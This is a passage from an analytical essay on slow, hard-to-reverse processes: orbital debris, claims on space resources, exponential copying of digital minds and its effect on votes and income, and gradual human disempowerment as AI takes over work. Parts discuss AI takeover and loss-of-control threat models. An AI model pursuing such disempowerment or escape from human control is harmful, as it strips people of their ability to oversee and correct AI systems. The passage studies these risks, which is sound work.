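The first version of the paper gave 2.8 days for June 2025, which Gizmodo reported in *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*. The researchers raised it to 5.5 after feedback from others in the field. The value still depends heavily on what counts as a close pass. With limits of 4.8 and 2.4 metres instead of 10 and 5, the Clock was 701 days in 2018 and 23 in 2025. With either set of limits, it fell roughly thirtyfold, so the trend is much more reliable than any single value. The assumption of random motion seems acceptable, since a simulation using the real orbits gave rates of close approach within a factor of two.

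The Clock measures how much time operators would have to recover from a loss of control. It doesn't measure a runaway chain of collisions, and low orbit would remain usable after one collision, at higher risk. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred to hold their altitude, and for days close approaches were very hard to predict.

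Starmind would shorten the Clock further, and its satellites would be larger. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that they would be 70 to 75 metres across, compared with about 29 metres for a current Starlink. If the danger distance grows in proportion to length, as it does for thin rods, two such satellites would have more than five times the collision area of two current Starlinks. SpaceX argues that its light, flexible solar panels would produce little debris if hit.

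Thiele and colleagues also want to use the empty orbit of the early space age as the baseline for today's, because people tend to treat the conditions they grew up with as normal. A regulator who compared only 1 January 2024 with 1 January 2025 would have found no change, because the Clock stood at 6.8 days on both dates.

A veto-only guardian could ban weapons tests that blow up satellites. Debris from China's 2007 test and from an accidental collision in 2009 still makes up much of the peak in debris density at an altitude of about 800 kilometres. But the guardian could not veto an accidental collision, because nobody proposes one. Companies apply to launch another batch of satellites, which they promise to bring down.

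### Mines, bases and probes

SpaceX's application describes the data centres as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that could use all of its star's energy output, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse fear that whoever arrives first will claim the energy and materials in such a future, leaving control "concentrated among a tiny number of hands". MacAskill calls this "seizers keepers" and thinks a country, or even a company, could hold what it took indefinitely.

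Inside the solar system, this would happen gradually. Suppose two countries each double their space industry every year, and one started a year earlier. The leader's industry is always twice as big, but the other country can keep growing while material is plentiful. When the material runs out, the leader holds two thirds of it. With a head start of ten years, it would hold 99.9 per cent.

Each mine or base in space could later close. Under the Artemis Accords, which the United States and its partners began signing in 2020, operators can set up safety zones around their sites, where others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. A zone is meant to end when the work does, but if the work continues for fifty years, the zone might too, much as replacement satellites keep an orbit full.

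By contrast, in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The spacecraft would carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base at each destination, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

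If a probe travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a radio message sent a day after launch would catch up with it on day 100. But the probe would obey the message only if it had been built to, and it probably wouldn't carry enough fuel to turn round. The sender might still change what the probe did on arrival, though nobody else could count on doing so. A rival who launched equally fast probes a year later would reach every star a year after the first probes did.

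Even a guardian with only a veto could block such a launch, because the launch is a single irreversible act, but the guardian could not block the industry that makes a huge launch possible. A group with enough solar collectors to capture a thousandth of the Sun's output could gather an hour of the Sun's total output in about six weeks, and sending a few probes to the nearest stars would take far less energy. By the time a group had that many collectors, the guardian might be unable to stop the group.

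### Would first holders stay on top?

Goldstein and Salib answer in *Liberalism Forever* that early owners rarely stay dominant. They compare the worry about space with Marx's prediction that early industrial wealth would become permanent rule by a few. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and Andrew Carnegie's steel business, later part of U.S. Steel, had enormous early advantages, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

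Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever held them first. They add that an owner of raw material has no monopoly on new ways of using it, and that hoarding it encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company still gains too much power, they say, a democracy can break it up, as the United States broke up Standard Oil. They also think that clear, medium-sized property claims, even on a "seizers keepers" basis, usually work better than common ownership or tiny equal shares, because common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well and tiny shares make deals harder.

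This is a good answer for much of the solar system. Owners would be close enough to trade with one another, and governments on Earth could regulate a mining company while it still depended on Earth for customers and supplies. It works less well if the first holder is a country, because no higher government could break up the holdings of the world's strongest country the way the US government broke up Standard Oil.

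Trade also spreads resources without necessarily spreading wealth. Rockefeller kept his shares in the companies that replaced Standard Oil and grew richer after the break-up. Suppose one owner holds 99 star systems and another holds one. The second might put another system to much better use, but has only one system's output to pay with. Goldstein and Salib themselves write, in summarizing the economic theory, that markets can reach any efficient outcome "given a suitable initial distribution". MacAskill similarly says that owners might sell or give away star systems without erasing the influence of the first allocation.

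MacAskill assumes that star systems would be much easier to defend than to attack. That is plausible, since an attacker would have to carry weapons across light years while the defender could draw on a whole star's energy. But nobody has tested it, and MacAskill accepts that attackers eventually overcame the advantages of castles and trenches. If he is wrong, first holders could lose their systems, but through war rather than the trade and regulation that Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

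If he is right, the lessons of Standard Oil mostly stop applying once the first settlers have taken every star within reach. New oil producers could drill in fields that Standard Oil didn't control, but latecomers to space would find no unclaimed stars. Better technology could get more out of each star, but the largest owners could use it too. Goldstein and Salib imagine democratic federations among the stars. Settlers might bring such institutions with them, but imposing them later would be much harder. A regulator on Earth that ordered an owner 100 light years away to give up some of its stars would wait 200 years for a reply, and could not enforce the order if the owner refused.

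## Population growth of digital minds

Adding a digital mind might take only a copy command and a spare computer. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have examined how such easy copying would affect societies that distribute power and income per person.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a population of digital minds could grow exponentially because software is easy to copy. Human parents need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it to adulthood, while a copy of an adult mind would be an adult immediately. Investors could keep buying computers to run more copies as long as the minds earned more than the computers cost. A digital population could therefore change as much in part of one human lifetime as human populations do over centuries.

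Some philosophers argue that a mind with the same abilities and conscious experience as a person would have the same moral status, whether it ran on neurons or chips. This assumes that a computer can be conscious, which others deny. If it can, each copy of a digital mind may have its own claim to life, income and a vote. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

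*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the argument for mixing up the claim that a single digital mind could get more well-being than any human from the same resources with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans by sheer number. The criticism seems fair, but numbers alone are enough to cause the political problem.

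### Twenty doublings

Suppose one million digital minds are running and their number doubles every six months.

| Time | Doublings | Minds running | Minds to stop to undo the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 million | none |
| 3.5 years | 7 | 128 million | 64 million |
| 6.5 years | 13 | 8.2 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 10 years | 20 | 1.05 trillion | 524 billion |

After 13 doublings there are roughly as many digital minds as people. The Mars towns were all the same size, so emptying the fortieth was no harder than emptying the first. But undoing the latest doubling of digital minds always means stopping half of those then running, so the number that would have to be stopped also doubles every six months.

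Suppose a population of one million digital minds doubles every six months, and people would stop up to 100 million minds, but no more, to return it to its original size. They could still do so after six doublings, which would mean stopping 63 million minds, but not after seven, which would mean stopping 127 million. Raising the limit tenfold, to a billion, would move the point of no return to the tenth doubling, only 18 months later.

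A guardian might not notice that the population keeps doubling, because it would receive separate requests from many companies, perhaps for a million copies each. The first such request would double the population, but a request of the same size in the tenth year would add about 0.0002 per cent.

### Forecasts of growth

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to benefit or suffer. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible and a 20 per cent chance that someone will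 have created one by 2030, rising to 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how quickly the total capacity of all digital minds to benefit or suffer would grow. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years to match a million, five to match a billion and ten to match a trillion. Going from a billion to a trillion in five years takes about ten doublings, or one every six months, so the example above is not extreme by these forecasts.

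The forecasts are weak evidence, though. Some respondents expected growth to take centuries or never to reach a trillion. The question also assumed something the median respondent thought less likely than not. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds important. Respondents plausibly suggested that growth could start fast because companies could switch the computers they had used for training to running copies. They also named things that could slow growth, including shortages of energy and capital, weak demand and government bans.

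In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counted systems that have enough of certain visible traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. He estimated demand for each kind of product, from virtual friends to robot pets. His median estimate is about 5 million systems in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 560 million in 2040. On these figures, the population doubles about every eleven months until 2035 and about every four years after that.

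Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does. That is somewhat reassuring, because each person wants only a limited number of artificial friends. But demand for artificial workers or inhabitants of simulations may not depend on how many humans there are, and the upper end of his range for 2035 is 20 billion digital minds.

Digital minds are also hard to count. One model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends, which Shiller would count as a hundred minds. A government that gave each digital mind a vote would have to decide whether that cluster had one vote or a hundred. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* more generally criticises Bostrom and Shulman for adapting ideas from human rights to beings that those ideas may not fit.

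### Deletion, pausing and a halt to copying

Copying an ordinary program is easy to reverse, since the owner can delete the copy and lose nothing. If the program is a mind with interests of its own, deleting it may be killing it. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is another instance, deleting it after a minute might destroy only a minute of memories. After a year the copy may have its own friends and plans, so deleting it does more harm as time passes, even if nobody makes another copy.

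Suppose that after 13 doublings people want to return to the original million. Deleting the rest would restore that number and free the computers at once, but if the minds have interests, it would also kill nearly 8.2 billion of them. Shulman and Bostrom add that these deaths could be especially bad, because minds that could have lived for a very long time would die young.

The owners could instead pause the minds and store them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of a system's running cost on this might be reasonable. They also think a person could survive as a computer emulation of their brain, much as someone survives a coma. By the same reasoning, a mind that is paused and later restarted survives, though it loses the time in between.

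Pausing comes closest to restoring the earlier state. But the 8.2 billion stored minds may have a claim to be woken, and a pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from death. Somebody also has to keep the archive safe and pay for it. Whoever controlled the archive and enough computers could restart all the minds almost at once, although creating them took six and a half years.

Halting new copies does the least harm to existing minds, but it doesn't reverse past growth. If people stopped having children, the human population would disappear in little more than a century. But as MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay, digital minds don't age, so 8.2 billion of them could keep running for as long as someone maintained the computers.

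A looser rule might let owners replace old minds but not add to the total. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to be under economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. If owners replaced every mind once a year, the population would stay at 8.2 billion, but 8.2 billion minds would die each year.

A guardian that accepted all this could treat every copy as irreversible and veto the first one, much as the CJEU counts the first hectare of lost limestone. But the birth of a child is irreversible for the same reason, and hardly anyone would want a guardian to veto births. Copying is obviously much faster, but that difference appears only when the copies are considered as a series.

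### Uncertainty about moral status

If digital minds lack moral status, deleting them does not wrong them. People could then undo all twenty doublings, although companies that had handed work to the copies would lose their labor. The danger would instead be in treating the copies as people, since votes and income given to programs without interests would in effect go to whoever controlled the programs. Undoing the growth might still be politically difficult. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of their creation, and society to be divided over them.

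A guardian would probably have to act without knowing who was right. Asking the minds might not settle the question, because respondents expected some systems without experience to claim it and some digital minds to deny it.

Suppose the guardian thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that copies matter as much as people. When a company asks to make some, the guardian may approve, reasoning that they are probably just programs, which anyone can delete. When somebody later proposes deleting 8.2 billion of them, the same 10 per cent chance gives an expected loss equal to 820 million human deaths, so the guardian vetoes the deletion. It has then approved the growth and blocked its reversal without changing its estimate.

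Some people reject this way of multiplying small chances by large numbers. A guardian could still avoid the inconsistency by asking, before approving any copies, whether it would later allow someone to delete them. If not, it should treat the copying as irreversible from the start.

### Votes, income and ownership

Digital minds could decide elections long before they outnumbered people. Suppose a country's 100 million human voters are split 52 to 48, and a company supporting the smaller side runs a million minds that vote as it wishes. If the number of minds doubles every six months, the company has 4 million votes after a year and can force a tie. After 18 months it has 8 million and wins, although its minds are only 7 per cent of the electorate. After three and a half years the minds could outvote all the humans combined, and could repeal limits on copying that a simple majority had passed.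 Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever could buy the most computing power would get the most votes.

Copying could also exhaust a basic income. Suppose a government pays 2 trillion dollars a year to 100 million people, or 20,000 dollars each. If 8.2 billion digital minds had the same right to it, everyone would get about 240 dollars a year, which might be enough for a digital mind but would not be enough for a person. Giving more to those who benefit more might be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that unlimited copying could push wages down towards the cost of running a mind.

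A government could avoid these problems by giving digital minds no votes and no income, but the computers' owners would then keep what the minds earned and could switch the minds off at will. Bostrom and Shulman worry that even a rule requiring consent might not protect the minds. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand for workers like it, creating an enormous underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment.

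They argue that society would need to monitor privately owned computers, since an owner could copy or mistreat minds in secret. They suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report crimes and then discard its other memories of the visit. A guardian with only a veto could not inspect computers and would have to rely on owners to ask permission.

### Limits and their fairness

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by imagining that people could pour garden debris into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. Countries would probably restrict this, either by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves exactly, the law might make them share their vote with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

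Goldstein and Salib would consider denying the vote to AIs that only do what a particular human wants, because such an AI's vote would duplicate that human's. For AIs with preferences of their own, they suggest limiting reproduction or capping AIs' combined share of the vote. The law could also require random variation in the political views of new AIs, or require their makers to give them basic liberal values. Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would need to be in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

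With a cap of 20 per cent and 100 million human voters, 8.2 billion digital minds would share 25 million votes, or one vote for every 328 minds. Further copying would not increase that total. But if one company controlled all the digital minds, their 25 million votes would still decide the 52–48 election. To prevent that, the cap would have to be below about 4 per cent. Random variation might work better, because the votes of minds that disagreed would partly cancel out.

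The main objection to these limits is that they are unjust to the minds they bind, since each of the 328 minds sharing a vote might be as thoughtful as any human voter. Shulman and Bostrom accept that similar limits on human reproduction would infringe people's liberty, and they ask whether favouring humans would be akin to racial supremacy. They answer that a limit may be acceptable if people would accept it for humans who could copy themselves as easily as digital minds can.

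That answer works better for limits on reproduction than for a cap on votes, because permits and deposits restrict someone who wants to make copies, while a cap restricts the copies, who had no say in how many were made. Goldstein and Salib say that the right choice depends partly on whether AIs have well-being that matters morally.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss dividing property into fixed shares, such as 99.99 per cent of resources for digital minds and 0.01 per cent for humans. They think humans could still be far richer than today, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. The human share wouldn't shrink as the digital population grew, but humans would depend on a vastly larger digital population to keep respecting it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though they recognise that designing minds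 to consent may be wrong in itself.

Designing most new minds to agree with their makers would also undermine a reflection period, because a long debate among such minds might only confirm what the makers already believed. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may depend on new generations whose views their elders did not fix in advance. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

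A moratorium on creating digital minds would avoid binding minds that already exist. When Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium until 2040, respondents leaned slightly towards thinking it would be good. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that it would delay safety measures and that people would create the first digital minds later, when the stakes were higher.

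## Handing work and decisions to AI one task at a time

Digital minds could take power from people by outvoting them, but even AI systems with no votes could leave people powerless if they did enough of the work that companies and governments now need people for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through the ordinary choices of employers, officials and consumers, and that people might never regain their influence.

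Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, boycotting or going on strike. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot stray too far from what people need. Soldiers may refuse to fire on the population they come from, and a government that lives on income tax has a reason to educate its taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues believe people underrate the second reason because nobody has seen a society that doesn't depend on human work and thought.

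### From one firm to the treasury

Suppose a parcel company pays 100 clerks 5 million dollars a year to decide on refunds. It gives the simple claims to an AI system, and a year later it lets the system decide every claim, for 1 million dollars a year. The company could hire clerks again at any time. But it has used the savings to cut its prices, so its rivals must save as much or lose customers.

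Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to spread to investment, hiring and the choice of suppliers, because a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. Firms that use AI also avoid the payroll taxes and labour rules that make employees expensive. Once people expect a kind of work to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which gives firms another reason to automate. Wages may rise at first, as they do in a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, but in that model they collapse before AI can do everything.

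The change affects the state through taxes. Suppose a country taxes wages and profits at 30 per cent, and AI doubles the country's output while wages fall by two thirds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 54 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

Revenue doubles from 30 to 60. The extra 30 would more than replace the 28 in take-home pay that workers have lost, so nobody has to be poorer and the government might be popular. But most production would now continue through a general strike, which would once have halted it and cut off the tax on profits. If the government has also automated its police and army, citizens have few ways left to put pressure on it when it ignores them.

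Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and need little from their citizens. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

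People might try to use one system to repair another. If wages collapse, the state can redistribute income, but citizens then depend for their income on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over what they believe. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying.

A harmful ideology has always needed living followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out. If AI systems could spread it among themselves, that limit would be gone. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the whole process, because people form the values they use to govern everything else through culture. It asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but cites only a 2014 work in support.

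### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) adds a second, accumulative kind. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

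Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only about a month of disruption.

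Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the world is now far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but since most economies recovered, it gives little reason to think recovery fails.

The accumulative hypothesis still includes an event that somebody might have stopped, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could run to its end without one, while electricity and shops keep working as normal.

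Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People form movements, strike and change their minds about technology, and he expects major conflict long before people lose control. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss one system restraining another and give reasons to think this may backfire. But they say little about what an angry public might do in the early years, while employers still need human workers.

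### Nobody to refuse

Each town on Mars and each satellite had an applicant, and Hungary's parliament voted on its laws, but the parcel company asked no one for approval. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes millions of employers, officials and consumers who each follow their own incentives. In its account, no AI system needs to seek power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event.

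A guardian could require an application for every task handed to AI. If a country has five million firms that each hand over ten tasks a year, and each review takes an hour, the guardian would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers and would be under pressure to automate the reviews. It would also have to approve nearly every request, because each step is easy to reverse. For example, a company that lets AI decide refunds can give those decisions back to staff the next day.

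*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability without any AI system gaining it, just as a town can lose control of its traffic without anyone else taking charge. Anyone watching only for a seizure of power may therefore miss the loss.

Handing over work one task at a time threatens three of the conditions for undoing a series of steps. The first is that somebody still knows how to do the work. Suppose a firm has 40 specialists, one of each age from 25 to 64, who retire at 65, and it stops hiring. After twenty years it has half of them. After thirty-five it has five, all 60 or older, who would have to train any replacements. After forty it has none. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, gave this risk as the reason for continuing to hire beginners,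 saying that without them "the well simply dries up". IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models such losses and finds a threshold of AI capability beyond which human skill drops suddenly and doesn't fully return when the AI is removed. Existing evidence, according to the paper, supports the model's rates of skill decay but not the threshold. The paper recommends regular practice without AI, like a fire drill.

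The second problem is dependence. A single firm can go back to human clerks, but it will lose customers if its rivals don't, and after a few years its software and suppliers may work only with automated systems. The same applies to countries. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason people have to evade it.

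The third is bargaining power. The people who would most want to reverse the process are those who have lost work, and people without jobs can't apply pressure by striking. Public officials can also lose the means to resist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports simulations in which institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These estimates follow from the assumptions in Sahoo's equations, which were not fitted to any real institution.

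These losses don't guarantee permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this would require both a loss of influence and a lasting lack of any realistic way to restore it. People depend on electricity, for example, but still decide how to regulate it.

### Layoffs and rehiring

Surveys of employers mostly count jobs. Job counts are only a rough guide to how much employers have delegated to AI, because a clerk who approves whatever the software suggests still counts as employed.

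Measured by headcount, delegation has gone less far than employers expected. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, 39 per cent expected one in the next year. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, 20 per cent of whom had cut staff.

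But the number of announced job cuts that American employers blame on AI is growing quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 from January to October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026). The count relies on the reasons companies give, and they may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Gartner (2026) thinks broader economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts, and forecasts that half the companies that blamed AI will rehire for similar work by 2027.

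Several firms have tried to measure how many employers have already changed their minds. The first row below comes from HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, the next two from People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*, the fourth from IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, and the last from Jacobs's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short*.

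| Who measured it | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Poll of 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs | Of organisations that cut jobs because of AI, 33% had refilled a quarter to a half of them and 36% had refilled more |
| Orgvue, March 2026 | Report on organisations that dismissed staff because of AI | 32% had to rehire |
| SHL, June–July 2026 | Survey of over 1,000 US workers | 19% said they had lost a job to AI and been asked back |
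| Robert Half, 2026 | Survey of nearly 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% of those who had cut a job because of AI had refilled it or a similar one |
| Visier, 2025 | Employment records of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies | 5.3% of laid-off staff returned |

The first four firms sell services to employers who are hiring, dismissing or reorganising staff, and all four relied on what people told them. SHL's result is hard to believe, because a fifth of American workers would be about 30 million people, some 250 times the job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in ten months. Visier used records, but it included layoffs of every kind and counted only people who went back to their old employer, so it would miss a company that hired someone new instead. Reversal is clearly common enough to notice, but we can't tell from these figures how often it happens.

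In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that staff were working overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted its assessment had been wrong. Ford says it has hired, promoted or rehired 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to fix quality problems that automated systems could not.

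These reversals support Jedlička, since workers and customers pushed back and employers listened. But the employers reversed course because the AI did the job badly, and they did so within a few years, while the experienced people were still around. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people, and no employer in these surveys had to reverse a decision to use AI like that.

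Individuals seem to want to keep some authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations, and found that they distinguished between letting AI carry out a task and letting it have the final say. But these are stated preferences, which may not match what people do, and a customer who wants a human to decide their refund doesn't control whether the parcel company uses AI to decide it.

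### The reply from voting and taxation

Goldstein and Salib think voters would stop this process. Voters do not want to starve, so if AI displaces most workers, nearly everyone will demand redistribution. The more the state redistributes, the more ordinary people have to spend, and the more influence they have over what AI produces.

How much they would have to spend depends on the tax rate. In the country above, wages are 20 and profits 180. If the owners of AI spent their remaining profits on more computers, the state would have to tax two thirds of profits and pay it all to citizens to keep household spending at 70 per cent of output. That is possible, but it is more than double the 30 per cent rate in the example. If the owners spent their profits on things they enjoyed, human demand would still drive the economy, but most of that demand would come from the owners.

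Goldstein and Salib also say that Kulveit and colleagues misuse the comparison with oil states. The comparison draws on a theory from the economist Hazem Beblawi, who applied it to states that rely on rents from abroad and need only a few people to collect them. He wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient". A government that taxed AI would depend on the citizens who owned the AI, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. Norway has a great deal of oil, and its government is still accountable to voters.

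Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's definition, but the argument can hold without it. The argument depends on how many people the government needs, which they recognise when they mention the few workers an oil state requires. If a million citizens own AI businesses, the government needs the cooperation of a million people, but if one company owns nearly all of those businesses, it needs only the cooperation of that company's board.

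They answer the second case by arguing that voters could expropriate the company or regulate it heavily, because politicians need a majority and the owners are a tiny minority. This assumes that elections would still bind the government after it had stopped needing most voters for anything else. Expropriation or regulation would also be harder if the company ran the ministries' software, or if the government feared falling behind a rival country that left its own AI companies alone.

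Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its people as nurses, soldiers and engineers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (roughly, by the amount of text it processes), accepts the comparison with oil states and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia better illustrates relative disempowerment, since its government spends generously on citizens who cannot vote it out.

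Goldstein and Salib doubt that wages must collapse. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Similarly, people might earn high wages doing work that AI systems are too valuable to spend time on. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages would fall instead if AI were short of something people also need to live, such as energy or land, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that shortage.

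The argument by Kulveit and colleagues therefore depends on governments listening to citizens largely because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service. Researchers could look for evidence of this by comparing democracies before and after a large rise in resource income to see whether their governments became less responsive. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how far delegation had gone even if employment held steady.

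Goldstein and Salib's argument requires that voters keep their power when they have little else to bargain with, and that ownership of AI is either widespread or easy to tax. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 50 per cent and two elections passed without higher transfers, that would count against their argument. Higher transfers would support it but would not settle the dispute, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to receive payments even as they lose influence. A better test would be whether a legislature could still pass a law that most voters wanted and the largest owners of AI opposed.

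## What the cases have in common, and whether a series can be detected

In all six cases, nobody with the power to refuse a step was looking at the whole series. In the table below, the reviewer is whoever could have refused a step, and the baseline is what the reviewer compared that step with. The row on digital minds describes the worked example of a population that doubles every six months.

| Case | What the reviewer looked at | Baseline | Did one actor plan it? | When the pattern became visible | Still reversible then? |
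|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected habitat | One project's share of a site | The site on the day of the application | No | For salt marshes, after decades of filling | Mostly not, though laws slowed further filling |
| Small mergers | One deal, if it was big enough to report | The market on the day of the deal | Some buyers did, but most deals were unrelated | For the Texas anaesthetists, after a decade of purchases | Perhaps, after years of litigation |
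| Hungary | One law or one person's case | European law on that point | Yes, one party | By 2013, three years in | Yes, but only with a two-thirds majority |
| Orbits | One batch of satellites | The fleet already in orbit | Companies plan their fleets, but nobody plans the debris | Predicted in 1978, measured closely in 2025 | Yes in low orbits, perhaps not in higher ones |
| Digital minds | One request for copies | The population on that day | Possibly | Whenever somebody counts them all | Only for about three years |
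| Delegation to AI | Nothing, because nobody reviews it | None | No | Partly, in surveys since 2025 | So far, for firms that rehired |

In the first four cases, outsiders did much of the work of finding the pattern. An ecologist wrote about the marshes, an economist found the mergers that companies had stopped reporting, a legal scholar described how Hungary's laws fitted together, and researchers built the CRASH Clock. All had records covering several years or more, which a reviewer of single applications had little reason to collect. But a pattern is easier to see once it has done damage, and few people write about a series that stopped before doing harm. We therefore can't tell from these six cases how often a guardian would have raised a false alarm.

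In most of the cases, the baseline also moved with the series. Hungary is the exception, because European courts measured its laws against fixed rules.

The cases differ in ways that affect detection. Fidesz could study its reviewers and adapt to them, as companies did when they stopped publishing the prices of small deals. Millions of employers handing tasks to AI don't coordinate to avoid notice, but none of them knows how much has been handed over in total. Researchers can estimate a physical point of no return, such as the one for orbital debris, but a political one can depend on the next election. A guardian might see the direction of a political series early and still not know how close it was to the point of no return.

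### Three baselines

Suppose a bay has 1,000 hectares of marsh. Builders fill 5 hectares a year and the rising sea drowns another 3, so 600 hectares are left after 50 years.

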